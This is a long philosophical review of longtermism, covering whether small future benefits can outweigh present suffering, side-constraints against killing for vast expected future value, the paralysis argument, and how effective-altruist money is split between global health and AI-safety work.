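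People often cite Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" as evidence that nothing can make up for one person's torment. The happiness of a whole city depends on keeping a single child in misery, and some citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child. He asks us to imagine instead that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness doesn't depend on the child's suffering, but the citizens would have to give up all of that happiness to rescue the child. Mogensen no longer has the same reaction to this version, though the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports that his own intuition survives a similar change. If Mogensen is right, the story is better evidence for a rule against using people than for a limit on what happiness can outweigh.

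Giving priority to suffering would not necessarily protect people alive today either. Suppose that 10¹⁴ people will live in the future and that one in a million of them, or 100 million people, will live in agony. A project with a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing all those lives of agony would prevent 1,000 of them in expectation. Someone who wanted to minimise suffering would choose that project over rescuing one person from torture now, even if they gave no weight to happiness.

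Some longtermists focus on suffering risks, which are possible futures with suffering on a vast scale. The objection that future bliss cannot excuse present misery does not apply to them, but they could still neglect people who are suffering today.

### Whether small claims can add up

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a driverless train heading towards an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop it, but this will make all the passengers late. With enough passengers, the total inconvenience might be worse than one death. Most of us still think the bystander must stop the train, however many people are on board.

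Someone who aggregates fully has to disagree once the train is long enough. At the other extreme, the philosopher John Taurek refused to add up even equal harms. Moreno (2022) retells Taurek's case of six people who will die without a drug in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* Five need a fifth of the supply each, and the sixth, David, needs all of it. Taurek asked for whom it would be better to save the five. It would be better for each of them and worse for David, but no single person would suffer five deaths if the five were not saved.

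Many philosophers prefer partial aggregation, which allows us to add up smaller harms only if they are serious enough compared with the largest harm at stake. On this view, we may save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, but preventing headaches, however many, doesn't justify letting someone die.

Suppose a project would give each of many future people a one-in-100,000 chance of a benefit worth 40 years of life. Forty years is about 350,000 hours, so each person's expected gain is about three and a half hours. The same money could instead save one person who is otherwise certain to die 40 years early.

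If we aggregate fully, the project is better once more than 100,000 people stand to gain. With 10¹⁴ people, its expected benefit is 40 billion years of life. If we compare people one at a time, each comparison sets three and a half hours against the patient's 40 years, so the patient always has the stronger claim. Partial aggregation also favors the patient, because three and a half hours is far too little to weigh against 40 years.

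Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, reaches a similar result from contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and they may not combine their objections. In longtermists' favor, Curran sets aside the non-identity problem and assumes that future people can complain just as we can. On these assumptions, their complaints are weak only because we can do so little to help any one of them.

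Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, uses two cases to separate small benefits from improbable ones. Lisa can spend a million dollars to save one person's life, or give it to a foundation that will reliably treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. Sarah can give a million dollars to GiveDirectly, a charity that would give cash to about a thousand very poor households, or to AI research with a tiny chance of greatly benefiting an enormous number of future people. Heikkinen argues that longtermists should favour the foundation and the research, while people who reject full aggregation should favour saving the one person and helping the poor households.

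Heikkinen thinks that almost all the longtermist projects proposed so far resemble one of these cases, and that preventing extinction resembles both. Any single project is unlikely to succeed, and coming into existence is probably a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty, if it is a benefit at all. A longtermist could limit the view to future claims as serious as present ones, which might mean concentrating on suffering risks. But that would leave out so much of what longtermists do that Heikkinen advises them to defend full aggregation instead.

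In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill gave the example of someone in wartime Britain deciding whether to fight. The expected benefit of enlisting to any other individual is tiny, yet the person may be obliged to enlist. Heikkinen replies that partial aggregation doesn't make small benefits irrelevant in general. You may have a duty to vote, for instance, but not if voting means leaving someone to die. This reply seems right, though it doesn't help those who reject aggregation altogether.

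Critics often say that aggregation ignores the separateness of persons, because it treats many people's losses as if one person suffered them all. Chappell (2025), in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*, argues the reverse, because if each person matters independently, torturing five people to death is five times as bad as torturing one to death. This is a good answer to Taurek, but it has less force against partial aggregation, which also lets the five outweigh the one.

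### Before and after the risk resolves

We can judge a risky choice *ex ante*, by what it does to each person's prospects, or *ex post*, by how people will fare once the risk has resolved. Curran illustrates the difference with a case in which exactly one of a million people will die of a disease unless everyone takes a pill that causes nausea. Ex ante, everyone has a complaint against the pill, because avoiding such a small risk of death isn't worth the nausea. Ex post, the choice is between one person's death and a million cases of nausea, and the pill is clearly justified.

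Longtermism might seem easier to defend if we judge claims ex post. In another of Curran's cases, a hundred million people each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease. We can either protect them all, saving about 5,000 lives, or cure Arthur, who already has the disease. Ex ante, Arthur's near-certain death outweighs anyone else's small risk. But if the risks are independent, we can be confident that thousands of people will die without protection, and ex post each of them has as strong a claim as Arthur.

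Catastrophes are different because everyone's risk is connected. An asteroid may kill all hundred million people if it hits, but it kills nobody if it misses, so no possible outcome has 5,000 deaths. There is only a 0.005% chance that protecting people will save anyone, so even on the ex post view, Curran discounts each person's complaint by 99.995%, and Arthur's complaint again prevails.

Heikkinen prefers the ex ante approach, partly because of an argument from the philosopher Johann Frick. In Frick's example, a million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine fails at random in 1% of them, while another kills 10,000 children, whom we can identify in advance by a gene, and saves the rest. Both vaccines leave 10,000 children dead, so they are equally good if we judge only by final outcomes. Most people would choose the vaccine that gives every child a 99% chance of surviving.

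Both approaches give counterintuitive results for ordinary disaster prevention. Curran describes a city of ten million people below a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of killing them all. The government can pay either for engineering work that would remove the danger or for treatment to save a dying man called Donald. The engineering would save 5,000 lives in expectation, yet Donald has the stronger claim on either approach, which Curran admits is hard to accept.

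Curran replies that governments should judge whole programmes of disaster prevention. A country that prepares for many floods, earthquakes and eruptions can be almost certain of saving lives eventually, whereas longtermist projects change the odds so little that no practical number of them would provide the same assurance. Curran acknowledges that a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives also seems worthwhile but may not pass this test, and that a useless project could qualify just by joining a successful programme.

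On this defence, the objection to longtermism depends on how much control we have. If a project could cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 50% to 10%, each person would have a strong claim to it, whenever they lived. Curran also allows for reliable ways of helping the future, such as leaving money in trust. Moreno likewise concludes that rejecting aggregation favours a near- to medium-term focus rather than concern only for people alive now.

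The objection isn't a reason to favour people just because they are alive today, either. Cutting extinction risk by one in 100,000 would save an expected 80,000 people alive today. But if everyone alive would otherwise live another 40 years, the cut is worth only three and a half hours of life to each of them. Someone who refuses to add up such small benefits for future people must also refuse to add them up for people alive now.

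### The cost of rejecting longtermism on principle

Some critics think longtermism would be false even if the future were vast and we had promising ways to improve it. Wilkinson works out what they would have to give up to hold that view.

Imagine a world with one person today, Ann, and two people later. If the present comes first, Ann has a great life, worth 1, and the later people, Bea and Cal, have lives that are merely okay, worth 0 each. If the future comes first, Ann's life is okay, and two different people, Dev and Eve, are born later and have great lives. A person-affecting critic denies that the second case is better, because Ann loses and nobody who would have existed in the first case gains.

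But if it makes no difference who has which life, putting the future first is exactly as good as an outcome in which Ann and Bea have great lives and Cal has an okay one. That outcome is better than putting the present first, because the same three people exist, Bea gains and nobody loses. So putting the future first is also better than putting the present first.

The critic can answer that it does matter who people are, and Wilkinson grants that this may not be a great cost. But a further possible outcome makes the answer harder to defend:

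| Outcome | Ann | Bea | Cal | Dev | Eve | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present first | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Future first | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| Third outcome | – | 1 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Any two of these outcomes have exactly one person in common. If we side with that person, as the critic sided with Ann, we get a circular ranking in which "present first" beats "future first", which beats the third outcome, which beats "present first".

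Calling all three outcomes equally good doesn't help. If we improve Cal's life from 0 to 1, "present first" becomes better than it was, and so better than the third outcome. But Bea, the only person who exists in both, is worse off in "present first", so the critic's reasoning implies that "present first" cannot be better.

The critic could accept that "better than" is sometimes circular, or deny that we can always rank outcomes with the same number of people. Wilkinson finds both options hard to believe. The second seems more defensible, and Mogensen also finds it plausible that some populations are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. But a critic who takes the second option can no longer say that helping present people is always better in such cases.

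Appealing to risk also has drawbacks. Suppose guaranteeing a great future would be better than improving the present. Now suppose each future person instead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fantastic life and otherwise has an okay one. If the gap in well-being between a fantastic life and an okay one is more than a thousand times the gap between a great life and an okay one, everyone's expected well-being rises. If a change that improves everyone's prospects is an improvement overall, then even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fantastic future is better than a certain benefit to people today.

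It is open to doubt whether any life could be that good, and whether people should always maximise their expected well-being. Wilkinson shows that it is enough to make the weaker assumption that the timidity Beckstead and Thomas describe is a mistake in choices about one person's life. That still requires there to be no upper limit on how good a life can be.

Wilkinson has another argument, which does not assume the superiority of a great future. It relies partly on the principle that events our choices cannot affect, such as how well the ancient Egyptians lived, should not change which option is better. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) is unpersuaded by a related argument for staking a lot on tiny probabilities. Wilkinson uses a weaker version of the principle, which applies only when the unaffected events are statistically independent of the options.

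Most of these results also apply to preventing extinction if we assume that adding a person with an extremely good life does not make an otherwise improved world worse.

But the results concern only which options are better. Curran and Heikkinen can accept all of Wilkinson's principles and still think we ought to save the patient who will otherwise die, because no future person has as strong a claim to our help.

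## Deciding whether a better outcome would permit harming people now

Suppose longtermists are right about value, and a plan that hurts people alive today would do enough good later to make the world better overall. We would still have to ask whether anyone should carry out the plan, or whether doing so is even morally permissible.

Deontic strong longtermism answers part of that question. Under this thesis, people facing the most important decisions of today ought to choose an option that does close to the most good possible for the far future, and much more good there than in the near future. "Ought" here depends on the evidence a person has at the time, so someone who makes a sensible choice that turns out badly has done nothing wrong.

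### What the stakes-sensitivity principle covers

Greaves and MacAskill derive this thesis from their stakes-sensitivity argument. Its principle, that "one ought to choose a near-best option", applies only if a great deal of value is at stake, the choice involves "no serious side-constraints", and any personal prerogatives are minor by comparison.

They defend the principle by pointing out how odd it would be to ignore the stakes. Kant notoriously held that you may not lie even to save a friend's life. In wartime, people plausibly lose their ordinary permission to enjoy luxuries, live with their families and avoid serious danger. The principle still leaves room for absolute prohibitions and for acts that are always permissible, perhaps including saving your own child.

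The condition about side-constraints means the principle doesn't apply to a plan that involves killing people, so the argument as stated doesn't justify direct harm. But it doesn't forbid direct harm either, so any prohibition has to come from a longtermist's other moral views, and a longtermist who believes in no side-constraints won't have one.

Greaves and MacAskill think the principle applies most clearly to choosing a career and to deciding where to give money already set aside for charity. They are less sure how much a person or a society should set aside, though they doubt that rich countries set aside anywhere near the most that morality could require. These are all cases of withholding help. The principle does not specify how large a risk to other people must be before it counts as a serious side-constraint.

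The earlier 2019 wording, which Mogensen discusses, went further. On that version, constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant when the stakes are high, so one should simply do whatever is best, even if that means killing. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* says that longtermist philosophers have reformulated their view so that it doesn't depend on unusual ethical assumptions, and the 2021 wording is a good example.

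However, the reasoning behind the principle could also justify harms that the principle rules out. Greaves and MacAskill write that a plausible moral theory becomes "more consequentialist in output as the axiological stakes get higher". If high stakes can override a promise or a right to stay out of danger, we need some reason why even higher stakes could not override the rule against killing.

They reject the guillotine because they accept a near-absolute constraint on harming people and because they think gentler means will almost always exist. The second reason is probably true, but a utilitarian could give it too, and it allows exceptions. When no gentler means exist, only the constraint would protect anyone.

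### Whether a better future creates a duty

Some philosophers reject the principle even for choices between good causes. Mogensen uses a case from Scanlon in which Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think we ought to free him, no matter how many viewers would miss the rest of the match.

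Mogensen accepts that with enough viewers, leaving Jones there would be the better outcome. We could replace his pain with slightly milder pain for many more people, and repeat this until we reach an enormous number of annoyed football fans. If each step is an improvement, the last outcome is better than the first.

The same reasoning doesn't work for what we ought to do. In an example Mogensen takes from Kamm and Frick, you ought to divert a train away from five people even though it will kill one person on another track. You also ought to let the train kill the five rather than stop it by pushing someone in front of it, even if that person would survive with terrible injuries. Together, these judgments suggest that you ought to divert the train onto a person rather than push that same person. That conclusion is wrong, because pushing would leave the person alive and harm nobody else.

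Mogensen argues against the 2019 wording, but the case is also a problem for the later one. Leaving Jones in pain means failing to help him, which does not normally count as breaking a side-constraint, and the rescuer would lose nothing by freeing him. So the principle seems to imply that we should let the match finish. Greaves and MacAskill could reply that abandoning Jones does violate a serious constraint. But then letting a child die of malaria might violate one too, and the principle would no longer cover the donations they have in mind.

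Mogensen thinks the main obstacle is the non-identity problem. In one example, Hiroko has an infection, and if she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes, as many people do, that blindness lowers well-being, and agrees that waiting would be better. But it is permissible for Hiroko to have a blind child rather than no child, and to have no child rather than a sighted one. It is hard to explain why it would then be wrong for her to have the blind child rather than the sighted one.

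If she may conceive without waiting once, she may presumably do so every time she faces the same choice. Over enough repetitions, the difference in value between always waiting and never waiting becomes as large as we like, but she never has a duty to wait.

Mogensen explains this by distinguishing a reason's power to justify an act from its power to require one. You may break a lunch date to attempt a dangerous rescue. You may also stay at home playing video games rather than attempt the rescue. But you may not break the lunch date to play video games. The chance to save a life justifies breaking the date, but it doesn't require you to attempt the rescue. Perhaps the value of future happy lives can also justify an act without requiring it.

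Greaves and MacAskill reply that this kind of argument would implausibly leave governments with little obligation to prevent damage from climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people who don't yet exist, and any climate policy will change which people are born. This is a strong reply, although a version of Mogensen's view keeps the duty to prevent lives that are not worth living, and governments also have living citizens to protect.

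The view removes the duty to create a better future but leaves a reason to create one, and that reason can make otherwise wrong acts permissible. The reason grows stronger with the value of the lives created, which is more worrying for anyone who fears what longtermists might do. Mogensen uses the view to explain why a couple may have a child even if this makes their existing children somewhat worse off. With 10¹⁴ happy lives at stake, the same kind of reason might justify much greater harm. A critic who uses this view to avoid longtermist demands still needs side-constraints to protect people alive today.

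Charlotte Unruh's different objection is that the principle treats helping others as a general duty to do the most good, with exceptions only for our own interests. She thinks the duty is limited from the start. We must help others often enough, but we have latitude about whom to help.

Chappell answers with a thought experiment about a man drowning in a pond. You can press a button that sends a robot lifeguard to save him, and you give up nothing by pressing it. It would be indecent to refuse on the grounds that you are committed to music and saving him does nothing for music. Chappell then adds a second button that would support the arts, and you can use only one of the two. Some people may think you can choose the arts and let the man drown. Hardly anyone would think so if the lifesaving button would prevent a genocide.

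The example shows that the number of people we can help matters even when we can choose among good causes. But each victim of a genocide has an overwhelming claim to rescue, and the button is certain to save them. A typical longtermist project gives each future person only a tiny chance of benefiting, so Curran and Heikkinen could press the button and still reject the project.

Chappell also defends the principle as extremely modest, because it is compatible with an absolute ban on killing. He contrasts it with moderate deontology, on which even the most serious constraints give way when enough is at stake. This answers people who find the principle too demanding well, but it won't reassure anyone who was relying on the principle to rule out atrocities.

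### Caring more about people now

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener explains why ordinary loyalty to our contemporaries doesn't settle the matter. We may owe more to relatives, friends and people who have helped us, but we also owe a lot to strangers. If future people count as much as strangers do, and there are 10²⁴ of them, their interests still outweigh those of people alive today. This would be true even if each future person counted a hundred thousand times less.

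Riedener therefore looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about present strangers. One is that we have no idea what will make life good in a million years. Perhaps people will enjoy art made from moving magnets, which we would not enjoy. Someone who devotes their life to goods they cannot appreciate is like Leah, a Zen teacher who has never experienced the clarity of mind she recommends to her students.

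Another problem is that helping to make good future lives possible may add little meaning to our own. Suppose Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, who has a very good life. Both helped to make that life possible, but doing so gives more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because Imani's virtues and interests reflect how Djamila raised her. Our influence on the distant future is even more accidental than Egan's.

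Riedener concludes that morality cannot require anyone to live wholly by longtermist aims, however many future people there are. This conclusion doesn't give present people priority in every choice, and Riedener thinks we should spend much more on the far future than we do.

The argument assumes that a good life includes varied goods such as friendship and achievement. Riedener accepts that if only pleasure mattered, we could authentically care about future pleasure. The argument also seems weaker against people who want to prevent future torment, since agony is easier to understand than magnetic art. And it mainly supports helping people now, whereas being willing to injure them for the sake of the future is a different kind of mistake.

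### Killing one person to save many

Moral theories disagree about when, if ever, a good enough result permits killing. Act utilitarians think the right act is the one with the best expected outcome. Absolutists think some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever the result. Threshold deontologists accept a strong rule against killing but allow exceptions when enough is at stake.

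The table assumes that the killing has no other effects and that the threshold is a million lives.

| Theory | Kill one to save five | Kill one to save a million | Kill one for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absolutism | No | No | No |
| Threshold deontology | No | Yes | Depends on how the threshold treats risk |

Absolutists can reject any atrocity proposed on longtermist grounds without weighing numbers, but they must let a million people die rather than kill one. Threshold deontology avoids this and matches what many people believe about emergencies, but it also means that killing could be permissible if a large enough future were at stake.

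The gamble in the last column has an expected value of ten million lives, ten times the threshold. Whether that is enough depends on how we apply moral rules to uncertain choices. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) use a method from the philosopher Seth Lazar. We score each possible outcome by how strongly our moral reasons favour it, including any wrong we would do in bringing it about, and then weight each score by the outcome's probability.

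If saving a million people just makes up for killing one, the killing counts as minus one million and the gamble's expected benefit as plus ten million. The total is plus nine million, so the killing is permissible. Any chance better than one in ten billion would be enough. If the future held 10²⁴ people, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, the chance could be as low as one in 10¹⁸.

A threshold deontologist can resist this by requiring the killer to be reasonably sure of saving a million people. In all but one of a billion such gambles, the victim dies and nobody is saved.

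There is a reason for this requirement. When a killing would certainly save a million people, each of them would otherwise die, so each has as strong a claim as the victim. In the gamble, each future person has only a one-in-a-billion chance of benefiting. If the benefit is 40 years of life, each person's expected gain is about 1.3 seconds. Someone can think that a million lives outweigh one but deny that any number of 1.3-second gains would outweigh a life.

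Refusing such gambles isn't necessarily irrational either. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) examines an alternative to maximising expected value, under which we must reject an option only if another offers at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Uncertainty about the rest of the world makes this rule surprisingly strict for ordinary risks, but the rule leaves people much freer to turn down tiny chances of enormous benefits.

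It is hard to decide how sure the killer must be that the killing will save others. A fixed requirement of 99% would forbid killing one person for a 98% chance of saving the whole world. If we relax the requirement as the benefit grows, we move back towards multiplying the probability of success by the number of lives saved. Threshold deontologists can take a position in between, but they have to specify it, and the idea of a threshold doesn't determine what it should be.

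Someone unsure which moral theory is right faces a similar problem. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) imagines a firefighting robot that gives utilitarianism a 99% chance of being correct and a deontological theory 1%. If the robot multiplies each theory's scores by its probability and adds the results, the deontological theory alone will decide what the robot does if it attaches enormous weight to its obligations. This might prevent a killing, but if that weight is finite, the welfare of enough future people could outweigh it.

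### The president and the doomsday weapon

In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagined a case that shows why these calculations worry people. The head of the CIA tells the American president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who takes Bostrom's reasoning literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

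Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Removing a one-in-a-million risk to them would save ten billion lives in expectation, more than a hundred times Germany's population of about 84 million. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, it would save 8,000, so the strike looks worthwhile only when future people are included.

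A utilitarian president has good reasons not to launch a nuclear attack on Germany. The police could look for the man, and the attack might start a wider war with far more than a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity. In any realistic version of the case, these reasons are decisive. But few people would say that killing 84 million Germans is wrong mainly because it might be counterproductive.

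Greaves and MacAskill, like an absolutist, can also object that the strike violates about as serious a side-constraint as there could be. A threshold deontologist who requires confidence of success would reject the strike too, because the lunatic would almost certainly have failed anyway.

A threshold deontologist who multiplies the threshold by the number of killings gets a less comfortable answer. If each killing needs a million lives to justify it, 84 million killings need 84 trillion. The strike falls short of that threshold by a factor of 8,400 if there are 10¹⁶ future people, but exceeds it by a factor of about 12,000 if there are 10²⁴. Whether the president may destroy a country would then depend on how likely we think people are to settle the galaxy.

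Häggström still thinks longtermism "has a lot going for it", but he now considers it an impractical detour when arguing for action against the risk of extinction from AI, because the possibility that AI might kill everyone alive is reason enough to act.

### Exposing people to danger without their consent

Imposed risk is harder for absolutists to handle than deliberate killing. As *Absolutist AI* (2023) explains, a duty not to kill does not settle how much risk of killing we may take. A duty that forbids only acts that are certain to kill would allow extremely dangerous ones, while a duty that forbids any risk of killing would rule out even driving to the supermarket.

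Ignoring risks below some fixed probability is an obvious compromise, but it fails to account for how many people could be harmed. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button that gives you a modest benefit but has a chance, just under the cut-off, of killing one person. Before pressing it, you learn that it might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. You should clearly reconsider, but a fixed cut-off would give you no reason to, because the probability hasn't changed.

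The acceptable risk must therefore shrink as the possible harm grows. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) warns against also letting it rise with the expected benefit, because this could soon turn the rule into an elaborate form of utilitarianism. That limit seems right, since we can be stricter about large dangers without accepting that a large enough benefit excuses them.

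Multiplying small probabilities by large numbers can then protect people. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers a physics experiment with a 2-in-100-million chance of killing all six billion people then alive. On ordinary assumptions about risk, running the experiment is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain, so it is acceptable only if those 120 deaths would be acceptable. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel that assessed the danger, thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

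De Rujula's reaction is understandable, but those 120 expected deaths would be among people who never agreed to the experiment. Someone can deny that a one-in-a-billion chance of a benefit justifies killing and still take a one-in-a-billion danger seriously, because the danger is a possible harm to people who have a right not to suffer it.

Consent would solve the problem if we could get it. Häggström notes that letting each person veto any project that endangered them would halt most technological progress, but that anything less would not be informed consent as doctors understand it. For advanced AI, he instead asks for democratic approval by well-informed voters, which he thinks nobody has yet obtained.

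Limiting each risk separately can also fail to limit the total risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of AI causing human extinction, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to every new AI model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

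### Whether the rule against harm leads to paralysis

The protections for people discussed so far come mostly from side-constraints. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that ordinary versions of these constraints have absurd consequences once we consider the distant future.

Even a trip to the supermarket can change who is born. Some of the people born as a result will kill someone in a car accident, and others will save a life. The effects grow with each generation, until the trip has contributed to many deaths and prevented about as many.

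MacAskill and Mogensen describe a pair of enchanted dice that give you a dollar whenever you roll them, but also save a life if you roll below the average and kill someone if you roll the average or above. Most people who believe in side-constraints would refuse to roll, because they think the reason not to kill is stronger than the reason to save. But driving to the supermarket for milk seems to be a similar gamble. If so, we should do as little as possible, like the devout Jains who end their lives by sitting motionless until they starve.

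MacAskill and Mogensen don't recommend this. They think so absurd a conclusion shows that something is wrong with the usual assumptions.

An action can be wrong even if the later deaths result from other people's choices. It is wrong, for example, to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even though the dictator will choose to use them and could have bought them elsewhere. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that we can also count as doing harm when the chain of causes is very complicated. They imagine a magician's box full of mysterious machinery, with a button that you know will leave a man in the front row dead. If you press it, you kill him, however little you understand about what happens inside the box.

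They prefer to avoid the problem by accepting a very demanding duty to help others, with a focus on the long term. This is awkward for people who rely on side-constraints to keep longtermism harmless. If this solution works by letting large long-run benefits outweigh the reason against doing harm, the constraint stops protecting people once a project's expected benefits are large enough. MacAskill also co-wrote the argument that relies on serious constraints to rule out the guillotine. The two positions are consistent, because accidental effects on traffic are very different from executions, but he needs to explain the difference.

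In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, Unruh (2023) explores the view that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it only when our behaviour increases someone's risk of harm, as judged in advance. As far as anyone can tell, the distant effects of buying milk are as likely to help any given future person as to hurt them, whereas a nuclear strike on Germany would make the death of everyone there almost certain.

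Unruh's view solves the problem while keeping the constraint where we most want it. In the dice case, if we have no idea whom the dice would kill or save, rolling them may not increase anyone's overall risk, so the view appears to lift the special constraint there too. Some people will find that hard to accept, but it is much easier to accept than having to sit still for the rest of our lives or having to give up the special reason against killing.

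### Firm rules for utilitarians

Act utilitarians cannot appeal to side-constraints, but most of them don't want people to kill whenever a calculation favours it. They can say that their theory describes what makes acts right, but that people will do more good by following firm rules than by calculating each time. Humans are biased and overrate their own plans, and institutions depend on trust. Critics often cite Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud as a warning against abandoning such rules.

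Chappell (2012), in *Counterexamples to consequentialism*, considers cases in which a terrible act supposedly has wonderful results. Chappell argues that a person who believes their own atrocity will be the rare beneficial one is probably not justified, but thinks the act could be morally acceptable if it were reliably guaranteed to cause no long-term harm.

This is a good reply to most fanatics, whose evidence is terrible. It is less convincing when the stakes are so large that even terrible evidence seems sufficient. Suppose a thousand people each become convinced that only a massacre of 10,000 people can prevent human extinction, and just one of them is right. A rule against massacres would save about ten million people from the 999 who are wrong. But if 10¹⁶ people are still to come, following the rule in the one remaining case would lose a billion times as many lives.

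A utilitarian can answer that mistaken massacres also endanger the future, by causing wars or destroying the trust people need to deal with real threats. If each of the 999 mistakes raised the risk of extinction by slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point, together they would do more expected damage than the one success would prevent. The size of the future makes no difference to this comparison, because it multiplies both sides equally. The decision then depends on whether people who feel sure they must do something terrible to save humanity are more likely to save it or to destroy it.

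History gives us little reason to trust such people, so a utilitarian may well be right to tell them never to act. But the ten million deaths hardly affect this calculation, because they are so few next to 10¹⁶ lives. The rule protects the victims only because killing them might be bad for the future.

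## Identifying what people alive today would lose

Longtermists mostly make recommendations about money, careers and new technology. Following these recommendations could deprive people alive today of help, put them at risk or, in some cases, harm them directly.

### Money for the poor and money for the future

More than 70 organisations direct donations on effective altruist principles. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that they directed about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. Roughly half came through Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The next largest was GiveWell, which looks for charities that save lives cheaply and spends everything on global health.

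| Cause | All organisations | Coefficient Giving | All except Coefficient and GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| Global catastrophic risks | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Climate change | 5% | – | 20% |
| Other or unknown | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Roughly $1 billion went to global health and about $600 million to global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and AI disasters. Spending on catastrophic risks was only about $240 million in 2024. Not all of this spending is longtermist, since people can also fund work on these risks to protect themselves and their children.

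The gap is closing fast. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed more in August 2026 than in all of 2025.

Funding for global health is growing too. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025, and GiveWell expects the 2026 total to approach or exceed $1 billion. The commitment in the title comes from Coefficient.

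Some of the money spent on AI would probably otherwise have gone to the poor. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". Coefficient tries to divide its money so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in any of its funds, so malaria and AI compete for funding. But the poor are still getting more than they did before, because Coefficient's total giving rose by more than half in 2025 and nearly every fund has a bigger budget in 2026.

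Claims that AI is taking money from global health have not held up well. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* first concluded that this was happening, then withdrew some of its early conclusions when fuller figures showed GiveWell maintaining its funding.

GiveWell says the needs of the poor far exceed what it expects to raise. In 2026 it lowered its bar for funding a programme from eight times its benchmark to six, so the weakest programmes it accepts do about three-quarters as much good per dollar as before, a modest decline. The $1 billion that Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026 could instead save up to 250,000 people from malaria, by Greaves and MacAskill's estimate.

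The loss to people alive today is help they don't receive, and its scale should trouble anyone who funds AI safety. But it is a strange reason to single out longtermists, because the same movement gave about $1 billion to global health in 2025, and most rich people give to neither cause.

Much larger sums may follow. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders of Anthropic, the AI company, say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of its stock market debut. That is 56 times what the whole movement directed in 2025. Nobody knows how they will divide it. Global health would receive $56 billion if they copied the movement's overall split, or $39 billion if they copied Coefficient's. Singer calls the new wealth a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty.

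A critic who objects to longtermism on behalf of those who suffer now should probably want more money for farmed animals as well as for people. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts the number of animals on factory farms at roughly 145 billion. The movement's 10% for animal welfare comes to about $200 million a year, or a seventh of a cent per animal.

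### Careers

Coefficient says AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages readers to join. It also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Whether the poor lose anything depends on what the recruits would have done instead. The poor lose a great deal if a gifted malaria researcher switches to AI, but very little if a number theorist does. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient tries to hire are also considering safety jobs at AI companies, where they could earn millions of dollars a year. Few of these people would otherwise have worked on global health.

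Berger's attention has shifted too. He spent most of his time at Coefficient on global health and policy, and at first doubted that the AI work was as important as his colleagues thought. He now assumes by default that AI will keep progressing rapidly. Nobody can measure the loss to global health when its advocates become preoccupied with something else, but it could matter as much as a budget cut.

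### Waiting for advanced AI

Advanced AI might cure most diseases, or it might kill everyone. Many longtermists want to slow its development to make it safer, which Bostrom's 2003 calculation would support, but some people would die during the delay while waiting for cures.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when developing superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities) would be best for people who already exist, leaving out future generations. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

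His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it:

1. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left.
2. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.
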